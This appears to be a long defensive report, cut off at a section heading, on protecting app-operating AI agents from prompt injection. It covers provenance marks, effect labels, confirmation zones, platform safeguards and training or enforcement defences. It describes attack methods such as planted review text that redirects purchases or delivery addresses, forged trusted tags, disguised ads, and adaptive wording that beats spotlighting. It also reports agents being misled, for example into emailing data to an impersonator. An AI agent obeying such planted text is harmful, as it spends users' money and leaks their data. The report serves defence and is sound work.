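Even a perfect record of sources would leave a gap. The delivery app might add a 20% tip by default. The developer supplied the tip, so no third party influenced the payment and the rule lets it through, although the user never agreed to it. Ahn and Lee deal with this by requiring two separate conditions:

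Allow(a) = SourceEligible(a) ∧ TaskAuthorized(a)

An action goes ahead only if its data came from an acceptable source and the user authorised its object, recipient and operation. The tip's data came from an acceptable source, but the user didn't authorise the tip. The content must also stay the same between approval and execution. If the user approves $13 and the restaurant changes the price a second later, the approval should lapse.

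### When strangers' opinions are the point

Suppose the user asks for dinner from the best-reviewed Indian restaurant nearby. Strangers' text has to shape this order, because the user has asked for strangers' opinions. Under a strict reading of the rule, every such request needs confirmation. Endorsement doesn't help much either, because it needs an independent source for the right answer, and here the reviews define the right answer.

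A partial solution is to let the agent use the ratings without reading the reviews. SA-CUA uncovers text that fits one of 24 fixed patterns, including prices, dates and ratings, because such text is too limited to express an instruction. The planner could then see that one restaurant has 4.8 stars and another 4.6. SA-CUA keeps the text covered where neighbouring elements could combine into a sentence.

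A rating can still be false, and a restaurant that buys reviews can move from second place to first. Seip and colleagues themselves warn that a single bit of untrusted information can steer a planner. A dishonest seller of the kind *DIBench* simulated aims only to win the sale.

A better version of the rule would treat each detail of the order separately. The user has agreed to rely on strangers' opinions only for the choice of restaurant. The agent may use ratings to make that choice, but it must take the address, payment card and spending limit from the user's request or saved settings. If the user set no limit, the agent should ask for one before it starts. The planner can work out from the request alone, before it looks at any app, which details it may base on ratings.

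Under this version, bought reviews can lead at most to a disappointing dinner within the user's budget. People who order for themselves already take that risk, and it is a reasonable one. The risk would not be reasonable if the user asked the agent to hire the best-reviewed financial adviser and transfer their savings, because bought reviews could then affect who receives the money. A platform would have to list details, such as the recipient of a large payment, that an agent can never settle from strangers' text without confirmation.

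### What became of earlier designs

Platforms and researchers have tried most of these components before. The web, for example, already has provenance labels for links. The "nofollow" label appeared in January 2005 to combat comment spam, according to State of Digital Publishing. In September 2019 Google introduced two more specific labels, rel="ugc" for links in user-generated content and rel="sponsored" for paid links. These two would cover the links in the delivery app's reviews and advertisements.

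Site owners have largely ignored the "ugc" and "sponsored" labels. In its 2025 survey of web pages, HTTP Archive found "ugc" on 0.5% of mobile pages and 0.6% of desktop pages, and "sponsored" on 0.5% of each. The older "nofollow" appeared on 32.3% of mobile pages. Many pages contain no user-generated links, so the share of eligible pages that use "ugc" must be higher. But HTTP Archive also reports that adoption has not moved, and suggests that site owners see little value in labels more specific than "nofollow". In a 2020 study for Ahrefs, a search-software company, Stox expected the new labels to stay rare unless someone forced their adoption or the systems that run websites added them automatically. Provenance marks for agents would probably also need to be required or added automatically.

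Bianchi, Corbetta and colleagues (2015), in *What the App is That?*, modified Android to show users which company was behind the app on their screen. The navigation bar displayed a green lock and a verified company name, such as "PayPal, Inc." The lock turned yellow and half-open if another app was drawing over the screen. They verified the name with Extended Validation, a type of web certificate issued only to legally established organisations, which then cost less than $150 a year. A small secret image chosen by the user guarded against full-screen apps that drew a fake bar. In a study with 308 people, participants detected attacks significantly more often with the modified system.

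Android's navigation bar still has no such indicator. The idea came from browsers showing a company's name in the address bar, which Chrome and Firefox both stopped doing in 2019. The design would not work as is for agents that rely on screenshots, because the researchers kept the secret image out of screenshots to prevent malicious apps from copying it.

Windows has had a trusted action zone since Windows Vista, and Windows 11 still uses it by default, though users can turn it off in the settings. When a program requests administrator rights, Windows dims the screen and switches to the secure desktop, a separate display where ordinary programs cannot draw or press buttons. Because Windows opens the secure desktop automatically, app developers do not have to do anything, but it covers only requests that Windows can detect, which do not include a payment inside a delivery app.

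Android Protected Confirmation comes closest to what the pay button needs. Google introduced it in 2018 as an optional feature of Android 9, supported first on its own Pixel 3 phones (Android Developers Blog, 2018). An app has the phone display a short statement, such as "Pay $13 to Saffron House". If the user approves, the app can sign the statement with a key stored on the phone (Android Developers, *Android Protected Confirmation*). The delivery company's server would supply a one-time number beforehand, then check the signature, the number and the exact wording before taking the money.

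The prompt runs in a protected part of the phone's hardware. The Android Open Source Project's *Protected Confirmation* describes the prompt as reliable even if an attacker has taken over Android's kernel, the core of the operating system. If a phone uses a physical button for approval, the same project's implementation guide forbids anything the kernel controls from setting the signal on the button's wire, so an agent that sends taps through Android could not press it.

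Few phones offered the feature. *Deprecate uses of Android Protected Confirmation*, an undated change to Android's source code preserved by the OmniROM project, marked it for retirement because device makers found it expensive to maintain and few app developers used it. Each manufacturer had to write its own display code for the protected hardware. KOCPC's news item *Google actually quietly killed Android's built-in secure transaction protection mechanism* dates the decision to around December 2023 and adds that no other manufacturer wanted to adopt the feature. A later change, also preserved by OmniROM, reversed the retirement notice as an "inadvertent partial deprecation".

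Android Developers' *ConfirmationPrompt*, the reference page for programmers, had no retirement notice when Google last updated it in February 2026. The feature still officially exists, but a developer cannot count on a customer's phone having it. According to the page, the prompt may also be unavailable while accessibility services are running. Many agents read the screen through those services, so the prompt could fail to open when an agent is about to pay.

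## Which of these protections do Android, iOS and Windows already have?

Apple, Google and Microsoft have all added safeguards for AI agents since late 2025. Most limit what an agent can reach or make it stop for the user's approval, and few help it work out who wrote the words on the screen. Apple comes closest to the three conventions because it labels actions by their effects, but it labels only structured actions, not the buttons in an app.

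### Apple labels actions by risk

A developer who exposes a function through App Intents can write the action from scratch or adopt a schema, Apple's standard definition of a common action. A photo app's delete function, for example, can adopt the schema for deleting photos. Adopting a schema makes the function available to the model behind Siri and gives it the schema's risk data, which reflects the action's side effects. Apple gives deletion as an example of a high-risk effect, and also names sending data out and updating shared content.

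Suppose hostile text in an email causes Siri's model to call the delete function. Before the function runs, a separate component combines the risk data with the current state of the system. If the combined risk is high, the system prompts the user to confirm. If the user declines, the app never receives the call.

Under the effect labels described earlier, a developer could call a payment "reversible" to avoid a confirmation step. That is harder here because Apple writes the label, but the developer still chooses the schema and writes the code behind it. If a function adopted a harmless schema and then charged the user's card, its risk data would be wrong, and Apple's session describes no check for this.

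The schema alone can't always determine whether an action needs confirmation. Setting a kitchen timer doesn't delete or send anything, but the timer's label can carry an attacker's instructions into a later request, as in the earlier example. Apple therefore considers it unsafe to always skip confirmation for timers. Instead, the system decides each time whether to ask, based on its current state.

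Apple does not say what that state includes, but its presenters warn about actions that run in a "poisoned context", so the system probably considers whether the model has read text from outside. If so, Apple already applies a rough version of the rule that third-party content should trigger confirmation. A request for a four-minute timer would normally go through immediately, but the user might have to confirm it if the assistant had just read a stranger's invitation. Much depends on whether the system asks for confirmation, because Apple describes no mark that stays with the timer's label.

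Apple also guards against a person who picks up a locked phone and speaks to Siri. Each schema has a default rule on whether the user must unlock the phone before the action runs. Developers may make the rule stricter, but if they try to weaken it, the app fails to build and the error message gives the minimum Apple allows. This enforces the standard reliably without a reviewer having to look at the app. But it works only because software can compare the developer's setting with Apple's. Software has no such reference for checking whether a developer has labelled a block of text honestly.

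Developers who build their own agents into their apps with Apple's Foundation Models framework can add checks at fixed points in the agent loop. A check called onToolCall runs after the model proposes an action and before the app carries it out. In Apple's example, a tea app uses it to ask the user to approve every order, and cancels the order if the user refuses. Another check, historyTransform, runs before text reaches the model. The tea app uses it to wrap posts from a public feed in tags that read "untrusted", a technique called spotlighting. Developers can also use historyTransform to remove personal data before the model sees it.

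These tags are the closest thing Apple's tools have to a provenance mark. They are optional, and they help only the developer's own agent, not another company's agent that reads the app's screen. Apple warns that an attacker can word the text to cancel the tags' effect. It recommends fixed checks, such as mandatory confirmation, as the baseline and treats spotlighting as an extra.

### Android hides sensitive elements from some apps

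Android has a label that developers can attach to individual parts of a screen, but it marks content as sensitive, not as untrusted. *Enhancing Android security* (Manuel and Clifford, 2025) presents the label, accessibilityDataSensitive, as a defence against malware that uses Android's accessibility services to read passwords and tap buttons. Adding it takes one line of code in Android 16. If a developer sets it on a payment form, apps with accessibility access cannot read the form or press its buttons unless they have declared themselves accessibility tools, such as screen readers.

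Malware could get around this by falsely declaring itself an accessibility tool. Google Play rejects apps that do so, and Play Protect, Android's malware scanner, blocks them on users' phones.

Google also linked the label to an older setting against tapjacking, in which a malicious app covers another app's screen so that users tap things they cannot see. The older setting makes a button ignore taps while another window covers it, and Android now treats every element with that setting as sensitive. Developers who already used the setting got the new protection without changing their code, but its reach still depends on how many had done so. Google could add provenance marks in a similar way, by building them into components that developers already use to display comments or reviews.

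The label can keep a misdirected agent away from a payment form, but it also blocks useful agents that rely on the accessibility services. It doesn't protect agents from hostile reviews, because developers have no reason to mark reviews as sensitive. It also probably doesn't affect agents that take screenshots through Android's debugging channel, as the independent agents described earlier do.

Android Authority's *Android 17 Beta 2 starts clamping down on apps* reports that Advanced Protection, an optional mode with stricter security, blocks every app except accessibility tools from using Android's accessibility services. Automation apps that depend on those services stop working when the mode is on.

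### Computer Control gives the agent a separate display

Android Computer Control, Google's system for letting assistants operate apps through the screen, is open only to assistants that phone makers preinstall. According to Google's guide, the assistant asks Android for a session and names up to six apps to use one after another. Android asks the user for permission and, if the user agrees, opens the apps on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes screenshots of that display and sends it taps, swipes and text. The user can take control at any time, and the assistant can hand it over, for instance so that the user can confirm a transaction.

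Android's published source code contains further protections, according to an analysis by utzcoz (2026). The permission dialog ignores taps while another app covers it, so malware cannot trick the user into agreeing. The assistant cannot operate the screens on which Android grants permissions. It also cannot start a session on a locked phone, and the session closes if the assistant's program stops running. The code allows five sessions at once, but Google's guide allows one.

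The code also includes a strict mode and a looser one, so a user's protection depends on which mode their phone uses. The strict mode confines the assistant to the apps named in the session, which would have kept the agent in the Broccoli case out of Android's settings. The looser mode lets the assistant open everything except the permission screens.

Computer Control also partly separates the user's taps from the agent's, which Liu and colleagues said current systems could not do. The agent's taps arrive through one virtual touchscreen and the user's, after a hand-over, through another. Android could use this to stop a misled model from approving its own purchase. Android would have to trust the assistant's software to pass on the user's taps, but planted text misleads the model, not that software. utzcoz describes no way for the target app to learn which touchscreen a tap came from.

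Provenance marks would be harder to add, because the assistant works from screenshots and would not receive marks in the accessibility tree.

### Who can keep an agent out of an app?

Google's guide describes no setting that lets developers refuse Computer Control. It says only that an assistant may limit which apps it automates. For now, Gemini works with a selection of apps, and McCullough lists food delivery, groceries and ride-hailing as the first categories.

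Users can refuse, either in the dialog or in the phone's settings. When the setting appeared in a test version of Android 16, the default was "Ask every time", according to 9to5Google. In May 2026, Google promised to add, later that year, a way to turn on automation for specific apps. According to Bayton's *New in Android 17 for enterprise* (2026), Android 17 keeps agents out of the work profile, a separate area for an employer's apps on a personal phone. Administrators can also turn off automation on company-managed phones, where it is allowed by default.

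Developers have one indirect way to keep Gemini from operating their app's screens. According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini does not operate the screens of apps that are available as Connected Apps. A developer who joins that programme can therefore have Gemini use functions the developer chooses instead of the screen. However, this requires extra work specifically for Gemini and has no effect on other companies' assistants.

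### Gemini's safeguards against injection

Gemini operates apps through screen automation, a beta feature available to adults in the United States and South Korea on certain Pixel 10 and Galaxy S26 phones. According to Google's help page, Gemini may stop and ask the user to take over for steps such as signing in, entering a password or payment details, and finalising a transaction. Gemini also aims to ask for confirmation before it sends a message or changes a delivery address, and it restricts itself to apps and actions relevant to the task.

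These are sensible places to stop, and they would cover the "Pay" button in the curry example. However, Google doesn't mention any label that an app can use to trigger the pause, so Gemini presumably has to recognise a payment from what is on the screen, where the attacker's text also appears. A user who takes over completes the order on the delivery app's own page, surrounded by the restaurant's text, rather than in a panel drawn by Android.

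On the help page, Google warns that malicious instructions inside an app could still make Gemini place an order without confirmation, change the delivery address or send messages. Users are responsible for whatever Gemini does, including unexpected purchases, and Google calls monitoring the task the most important protection. But much of the appeal of a background assistant is that the user can do something else. Someone who watches closely might notice a wrong address or an extra dish, but would be much less likely to notice the text that caused it, since nobody in the study by Li and colleagues spotted the faint text unprompted.

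In May 2026, Google also wrote that it was "building new safeguards" into Android against prompt injection, similar to those for auto browse, a Chrome feature that carries out tasks on web pages. In *Android Introduces New Privacy and Security Protections* (2026), Privacy Guides called Google's language on Chrome's safeguards "a bit vague" and complained that users still did not know how to protect themselves against injection on Android. The main safeguard added in Chrome is a separate model that checks Gemini's actions, but the help page for screen automation mentions no such model.

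### Chrome checks the action and limits the sites

Google says attackers can plant instructions in a web page's user reviews or in frames that show another site's content. In the curry example, these are the customer reviews and the advertisement. Such text can still reach the model that plans the task in Chrome, so a second model, the User Alignment Critic, compares proposed actions with the user's goal. According to Google Cloud, the critic receives only metadata about the action, so text on the page cannot reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planning model must make a new plan. 9to5Google reports that control returns to the user after repeated failures. Chrome also asks for the user's approval before sensitive actions such as purchases.

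The critic should be good at catching action poisoning. If the user asked for a curry and the planner proposes to send a message, the mismatch is obvious without reading the page. A seller who uses a deceptive description to win a sale is harder to catch, because adding the product to the basket fits the user's request and the critic does not receive the description. Whether the critic catches other kinds of data poisoning depends on what the metadata contains. For instance, it could not catch a changed delivery address if the metadata left the address out.

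Chrome also limits the agent to sites relevant to the task. It does this using origins, roughly the web addresses that content comes from, which browsers already use to keep sites apart. An origin works like a provenance mark that no developer has to write. The browser can use it to tell an advertisement loaded from another company's address from the page around it. But a customer's review and the shop's own text both come from the shop's address, so only the shop can supply the information needed to tell them apart.

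WebMCP, a proposal for web pages to offer structured actions to agents, could let a shop provide a function that returns reviews with a label saying that strangers wrote them. McCullough compares WebMCP to AppFunctions because both run on the user's device instead of on a server. But the function's label would not help an agent that reads the same reviews from the page.

### AppFunctions check the caller, not the content

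The safeguards in Android's AppFunctions mostly concern who may call a function. Android limits access to authorised assistants, and utzcoz found in the source code that it also checks the caller's identity, any restrictions set by an employer, and whether the function is switched on. It keeps a record of each call for seven days.

Consent is less consistent. Version 37.2 of Android's programming interface, a recent update to Android 17, lets a developer declare that the app supports asking users for permission while it runs. Google's *AppFunctionManager* states that without that declaration, the assistant gets "always allow" access by default when the user installs the app, though the user can withdraw it in the settings. Google describes this as a compatibility measure and plans to stop honouring the developer's choice in a later release. Until then, an assistant may need the user's permission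 to operate an app's screen but not to call its functions.

When Android does ask for consent, one answer can cover a whole task. Google's *AppInteractionSession* describes a session that tracks the user's consent, so an assistant that returns to the same app doesn't have to ask again. This reduces the number of prompts, but the user consents to the use of an app without being shown the amount or recipient of a particular payment.

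Google describes no equivalent of Apple's risk data. The sample declaration in Google's *android.app.appfunctions* gives a function's identifier, its parameters and the type of result it returns. It has no field for the function's effects or for who wrote the text in the result. According to Google's *AppInteractionAttribution*, Android 17's attribution label records why an assistant used an app, such as a direct request or a scheduled task. For a calendar app, the label could show that the user had asked for the day's events, but not that a stranger had written one of them.

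Developers cannot compensate by treating some assistants more cautiously than others, because from Android 17 apps receive each call without the caller's name. Google also strongly advises apps to behave the same way for every caller. The *AEP guideline* for Google's early-access programme requires apps to pass integration tests but lists no safety labels.

### Windows gives each agent its own account

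Microsoft announced its protections for agents on Windows 11 in October 2025. It kept the agent feature off by default and promised more detailed controls before a general release (*Securing AI agents on Windows*, 2025). *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) is Microsoft's fullest account, last updated that December, when the feature was still in preview.

Windows can create a separate account for each agent and run the agent in an agent workspace, a second session with its own desktop. The user can keep working in the first session while the agent clicks and types in the second. An administrator must first turn on a setting that applies to everyone who uses the computer.

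Giving agents separate accounts lets Windows reuse the protections it already has for computers with several users. An agent's access to the user's files is limited. It can request six common folders, including Documents and Downloads, and the December version lets the user choose, for each agent, whether to always allow access, be asked every time, or never allow it. Access to apps is less restricted, since an agent can use any app installed for all users. To keep agents out of an accounting program, a person has to install it only for specific users. Separate accounts also serve one of Microsoft's stated goals, which is to make every agent action distinguishable from the user's.

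Windows has its own form of structured actions, called agent connectors, which are small programs that let agents use an app's data and functions. Developers can register connectors in a central list on the computer. By default, Windows runs registered connectors inside the agent workspace and asks the user before letting an agent use them. But Microsoft describes no requirement for developers to declare the effects of a connector's functions or to mark strangers' text in its replies.

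Microsoft warns that malicious content "embedded in UI elements or documents" can still override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. The workspace limits the damage, but an agent allowed to read the Documents folder and use an email program can leak a great deal from inside it. Under Microsoft's principles, users should also be able to review and approve an agent's plan. The company does not describe a protected display for this, although Windows already has one in the secure desktop.

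### How the platforms compare

None of these companies describes a mark for third-party content on ordinary app screens. Provenance marks lag behind the other two conventions because they depend on developers, and no platform yet requires developers to supply them. In contrast, a platform can assess the risk of an action it has defined itself, as Apple does, and draw its own confirmation panel.

In the table, "missing" means the company documents discussed above describe no such feature. The table also lists Windows' secure desktop and Android Protected Confirmation, which Microsoft and Google did not build for agents.

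| Platform | Provenance mark | Effect label | Trusted action zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| iOS, actions called by Siri | Missing | Required for actions that adopt a schema; Apple sets it | Partial: the system asks before high-risk actions |
| iOS, a developer's own agent | Optional tags around untrusted text | Missing | Optional: the developer adds the confirmation step |
| Android, AppFunctions | Missing | Missing | Missing: consent covers the app, not the action |
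| Android, Computer Control | Missing | Missing | Missing: the user takes over on the app's own screen. Android Protected Confirmation is optional, and few phones have it |
| Windows, agent workspace | Missing | Missing | Partial: the secure desktop covers administrator rights, not payments or messages |
| Chrome, auto browse | Partial: automatic by web address, but missing for reviews on the same site | Missing: the critic judges proposed actions instead | Partial: the user must approve purchases |

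## Would an agent obey the marks?

A mark on a hostile review has no effect unless the agent's maker uses it. The maker can show the mark to the model along with the review and rely on the model to ignore any instructions in the text. Or it can build software around the model that reads the marks and blocks certain actions, whatever the model decides. Showing the mark is easy and leaves the agent free to use everything on the screen, but determined attackers usually find wording that works anyway. Blocking can prevent whole classes of attack, but it makes the agent fail at some tasks it could otherwise finish.

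### Showing the mark to the model

Spotlighting means altering untrusted text so that the model can distinguish it from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions. Delimiting puts special symbols before and after the text, and the model's standing instructions forbid it to obey anything between them. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with a symbol such as a caret, so the text is marked throughout. Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read.

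Hines and colleagues wrote 1,000 documents that each told the model to drop its task and reply with a single keyword. GPT-3.5-Turbo obeyed more than half the time when it summarised them. Delimiters roughly halved that rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero, though encoding also made GPT-3.5-Turbo worse at its assigned tasks. These were 2023 models, and every attack was a variation on the same simple instruction. Hines and colleagues advised against delimiters because datamarking and encoding work better and are also easy to build. They also warned that an attacker who learns the symbols can insert them too.

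Google's researchers later found that datamarking worked mainly by breaking up the attacker's words, which made the model less likely to read them as instructions. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), they inserted a marker into emails every eight characters. A provenance mark in the accessibility tree names the author but leaves the words intact, so it may protect less than datamarking did.

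The strongest evidence against relying on such signals comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested 12 published defences against attackers who revise their text after each failure. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks, fixed attacks beat spotlighting as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search for better wording succeeded more than 95% of the time. The 500-plus participants in a public contest found 265 more attacks that worked against spotlighting. The automated attacker had generous computing power and feedback, which a dishonest seller might not have. But the MobileProbe attacks described earlier needed only about eight trials on average against Gemini 3.1 Pro.

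### Training models to rank sources

A model can also learn during training how much authority each source has. Wallace and colleagues introduced this approach, called the instruction hierarchy, in 2024. In OpenAI's current version, the system message has the most authority, followed by the app developer's instructions, the user's request and the output of tools, which includes web pages and emails.

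Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Each source i can limit the model to a set of acceptable responses, Cᵢ. Starting from the top, the model narrows the set of responses still open to it, Bᵢ, as follows:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response remains; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

The model therefore ignores an instruction from a lower-priority source only when it conflicts with one from a higher-priority source. Read literally, this rule is too lenient for marks on an interface. An instruction in a review to add a family platter does not conflict with the user's request for a curry, so a model could follow both. Third-party text needs the stricter rule given earlier, that it never counts as an instruction.

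Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini against an attacker model that kept rewriting its messages to beat the latest version. On OpenAI's internal set of fixed injection attacks, the model went from resisting 44% to resisting 100%. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack it, offering bounties for success and letting them revise their wording. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one. Per attempt, their success rate fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. When a second copy of the model checked each response, the attackers succeeded on 7.1% of tasks.

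That is real progress, and the model lost little of its general ability. However, the human attackers were trying to make it break simple rules, such as keeping a password secret, and nobody tested purchases in an app.

*Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) comes closer to the stricter rule. It trains models to carry out only the instructions that a marked block designates, and to treat other text as data. Resistance to indirect attacks rose from 2.8% to 84.6% in a small model and from 0.7% to 79.8% in a larger one. Marks can change what a model does if it has trained on them, but about 15% of the attacks still succeeded against the small model and about 20% against the larger one.

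AgentHazard's training experiment shows how well a model can do without any marks. Liu and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images and text. The first had no extra training, the second trained on clean screens, and the third trained on screens with planted text. Both training sets paired the screens with correct actions.

| Training | Tasks completed, clean screens | Tasks completed, planted text | Misleading rate |
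|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.0% | 6.1% | 61.5% |
| Ordinary | 44.6% | 7.5% | 74.6% |
| Adversarial | 43.0% | 24.5% | 30.6% |

Ordinary training made the model four times as good at its job but also easier to mislead. Liu and colleagues changed a singer's name in a music app to an invitation to click, then examined which parts of the screen influenced the model. The ordinarily trained version concentrated on fewer areas, including the planted text. Adversarial training more than halved how often the model was misled and barely reduced its performance on clean screens. But the model still followed three in ten planted texts, which makes it unfit to handle payments.

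The test cases were harder than average, since larger models had got most of them wrong. The model also had to judge the text by its wording and appearance alone. Liu and colleagues conclude that training is not enough, and suggest separating the app's own content from third-party content in the agent's input. Provenance marks would make that separation possible.

### Enforcing the mark outside the model

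Data-flow enforcement tracks where each piece of information came from and checks this before the agent acts. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain the basic version. Every piece of data carries a label, trusted (T) or untrusted (U). If the agent derives z from x and y, the label of z combines theirs:

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y), where T ⊔ U = U

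One untrusted input therefore makes the result untrusted. Before each action, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. Under the "trusted action" policy, the agent can take a consequential action only if the decision and any details that matter are based on trusted data. Under "permitted flow", the agent can send data only to people who already have the right to read it. Provenance marks record who wrote a message, so the second policy needs additional information about who may read it.

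A model that reads a single review would taint everything it does afterwards. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, avoid this by splitting the work between two models, as SA-CUA does. In CaMeL, the planning model writes the whole plan before any untrusted data arrives. In FIDES, the planning model chooses one step at a time while the software hides untrusted results from it. It can ask to see a hidden result, but after that it can no longer take some actions.

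The protection in tests is excellent, but estimates of how much it reduces agents' usefulness vary. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), which introduced FIDES, reports a "modest loss in utility". Kolluri and colleagues put the drop in completed tasks at up to 30% on AgentDojo for systems of this kind. In *SPA* (2026), enforcement brought successful attacks to zero in 949 runs, but task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%. Without data-flow tracking, the same system had let through only four attacks, because it made its plans before reading untrusted text. Tracking therefore added little protection but caused most of the drop in task completion.

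Newer designs enforce policy while letting agents complete more tasks. *APPA* (2026) lets a blocked agent look for another route that the policy allows. Its agents completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks with no successful attack, compared with 35.8% to 45.0% for a FIDES-style setup that the researchers built as a baseline. With enforcement off, agents completed at least 90% of tasks, but at least 30% of attacks succeeded.

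*Flowsh* (2026), a system for agents that run commands on a computer, reports no successful attacks even if an injection gives the attacker full control of the model's output. The main advantage of enforcement is that an attacker who finds wording that takes over the model still has to get past software that does not respond to wording.

### What changes when the input is a screenshot

Most of these systems work with structured actions, such as a call to an email function, where software can check the recipient. A click specifies only a position. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out that the same click could log in, delete data or open a malicious site, so they left CaMeL's policies out of their screen version. Effect labels would supply some of the missing information by identifying what the button under the pointer does.

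Planning ahead is also much harder when the planner cannot see the screen. An average plan contained 4.9 actions and 3.7 branches for AgentDojo's structured tasks, but 41.1 actions and 39.7 branches for tasks on a screen, because the planner had to prepare for every notice or layout that might appear. Of the 109 test tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without protection, it completed 28% on the first attempt under CaMeL's design and 57% within five attempts. The higher figure applies only if someone can pick out the attempt that worked.

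Even then, an attacker can steer the agent into a branch already in its plan. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice, and the agent clicked it because its plan included a step for closing such notices. A check against the page's code caught the trick when the code labeled the surrounding frame as an advertisement, but failed when the advertisement's own code replaced that label. Advertisers must therefore not be able to rewrite the marks on their own advertisements.

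Screen agents can use the marks to cover areas that strangers control. *Secure-CUA* replaces each area with a solid block that carries a number and a short description, and clears the matching entries from the accessibility tree. Seip and colleagues measured the drawbacks of such covering. The table gives their results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. An attack counts as successful if it worked in any of three runs.

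| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, planted instructions | Attacks that succeeded, swapped details | Harmless computer tasks completed | Harmless web tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.2% | 43.6% | 58.3% | 90.9% |
| CaMeL-CUA | 0% | 0% | 8.3% | 9.1% |
| SA-CUA | 0% | 0% | 30.6% | 50.5% |

SA-CUA stopped every attack but failed nearly half of the harmless tasks that the unprotected agent could do. It also used 7.5 times as many tokens, or 4.2 times with caching, which lets the system reuse earlier input.

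Part of this loss comes from the lack of marks. SA-CUA has to infer which elements to trust, and it covers them when in doubt. Even with the better of the two models that proposed its rules, it covered 56.3% of the trustworthy elements on web pages. Accurate labels from developers would leave those elements visible and would probably recover some of the lost tasks. This is the best argument in these experiments for asking developers to supply marks. The agent still couldn't complete other tasks, because they depend on claims that nobody can check independently. Seip and colleagues give the example of buying a laptop that meets a condition only the seller's description can confirm.

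### Will better models make marks unnecessary?

Models are improving quickly, and a platform may not want to burden developers with a problem that model makers are about to solve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is the best evidence for this view. As reported earlier, no attack succeeded against it in 129 browser scenarios. Seip and colleagues also gave it ten of their hardest cases, with Anthropic's safety filters on, and it resisted every attack and completed every task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed in two of the ten, both times by emailing a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague.

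Guo and colleagues found that extra defences in the prompt, such as repeating the trusted instructions after the untrusted text, helped the original GPT-5-Mini but did little for the trained version and sometimes made it less robust. This also supports the objection, since marks that only remind the model to be careful may likewise lose their value as models improve.

But a perfect test score does not mean a failure rate of zero. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With a perfect score on only ten cases, it could be as high as 26%. *The Same Zero* (2026) adds that a zero produced by a model's behaviour may disappear on another benchmark, while one produced by a fixed rule holds wherever the rule applies.

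Small failure rates also add up. If an agent fails with probability p each time it meets hostile text, the chance of at least one failure in n independent exposures is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a failure rate of 1%, 50 exposures give a 39% chance of at least one failure. Halving the rate to 0.5% still leaves a 22% chance.

Real exposures are not fully independent. In the experiment with paid attackers, the trained model faced an average of 52 attempts per task. If each attempt had independently had a 0.4% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded on about 19% of tasks, but they succeeded on 11.7%, probably because some tasks were much easier to break than others. The formula therefore overstates the risk for one user who meets similar attacks repeatedly, but not the total harm across users. If a million users each met one hostile text, a 1% failure rate would mean about 10,000 misdirected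 agents, whether or not the failures were related.

Fifty hostile exposures may also be a lot for one person. Seip and colleagues cite a 2026 crawl of 1.2 billion web addresses that found 15,300 injections, about one per 78,000 addresses. At that rate, an agent visiting pages at random would need nearly four million visits to meet 50. But attackers will not place their text at random, since they have every reason to put it in the listings, reviews and messages that agents read just before spending money.

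Better models thus weaken the case for marks in tasks where mistakes do little harm, such as choosing a recipe. The case remains for large payments and private data, where even a rare failure is serious, and for the weaker models that run on phones.

### How often can an agent ask?

An agent that is unsure whether to trust some text can ask its user. If it asks too often, the user starts approving requests carelessly. Seip and colleagues warn about this problem, known as confirmation fatigue, and designed SA-CUA to avoid asking during a task.

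Marks can reduce how often an agent asks for approval. Many agents now ask before every consequential action, but an agent that uses data-flow labels needs to ask only when an action would break the policy. Kolluri and colleagues counted the approvals agents needed across the tasks they completed. On AgentDojo, basic tracking cut that number by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed. Their own agent, Prudentia, plans around the policies and cut it by a factor of up to 1.9. Prudentia needed no approvals on tasks that did not depend on strangers' text.

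Prudentia can also prompt the user to approve a piece of text instead of each action based on it. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten chores, the user approves the email once and the agent does all ten. That single approval matters far more, because a user who skims the email and misses a planted eleventh chore has approved that too.

Kolluri and colleagues counted requests and assumed that people would grant them. They did not test whether people read the requests, so a lower count shows fewer interruptions but not better judgement. Apple's choice to ask according to risk makes sense for the same reason. Marks could also improve the requests, since a request could highlight the one detail that a stranger supplied, such as a changed delivery address.

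### When a label earns too much trust

A wrong label can be worse than none because, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains, models trained to rank sources give more weight to anything with a privileged tag. Earlier attacks exploited this with forged tags that made ordinary tool output look like a message from a more trusted source. The software that passes marks to the model therefore has to keep them separate from the text and remove any imitations from it.

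Honest mistakes cause the same problem. Suppose a shop adds customer questions to its product pages and displays them with a component that its developers had marked as app content. A model that has learned to trust the mark has less reason to be wary of an odd instruction in a question than a model working without marks, and enforcement software would let the text through. Kolluri and colleagues promise protection only when the labels and policies are correct.

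Users could also read too much into a certificate. Someone who sees an app certified as "safe for agents" may stop watching a purchase they would otherwise have checked. Even accurate marks show only who wrote a review, not whether it is true or whether the agent will resist it.

Agents can limit the damage by treating the marks differently. An agent should always be more cautious when it sees a third-party mark, because a developer gains little by applying one falsely. It should never treat an app mark alone as authorisation for a payment, because careless or dishonest developers will sometimes put that mark on the wrong text.

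## How much does app review catch?

If Apple or Google certified interfaces, it would probably do so through app review, which already checks every app before it is listed. Reviewers mostly look for bad apps rather than hostile text inside good ones, but their record is still the best available guide to how well checks before release protect people.

### What reviewers look at

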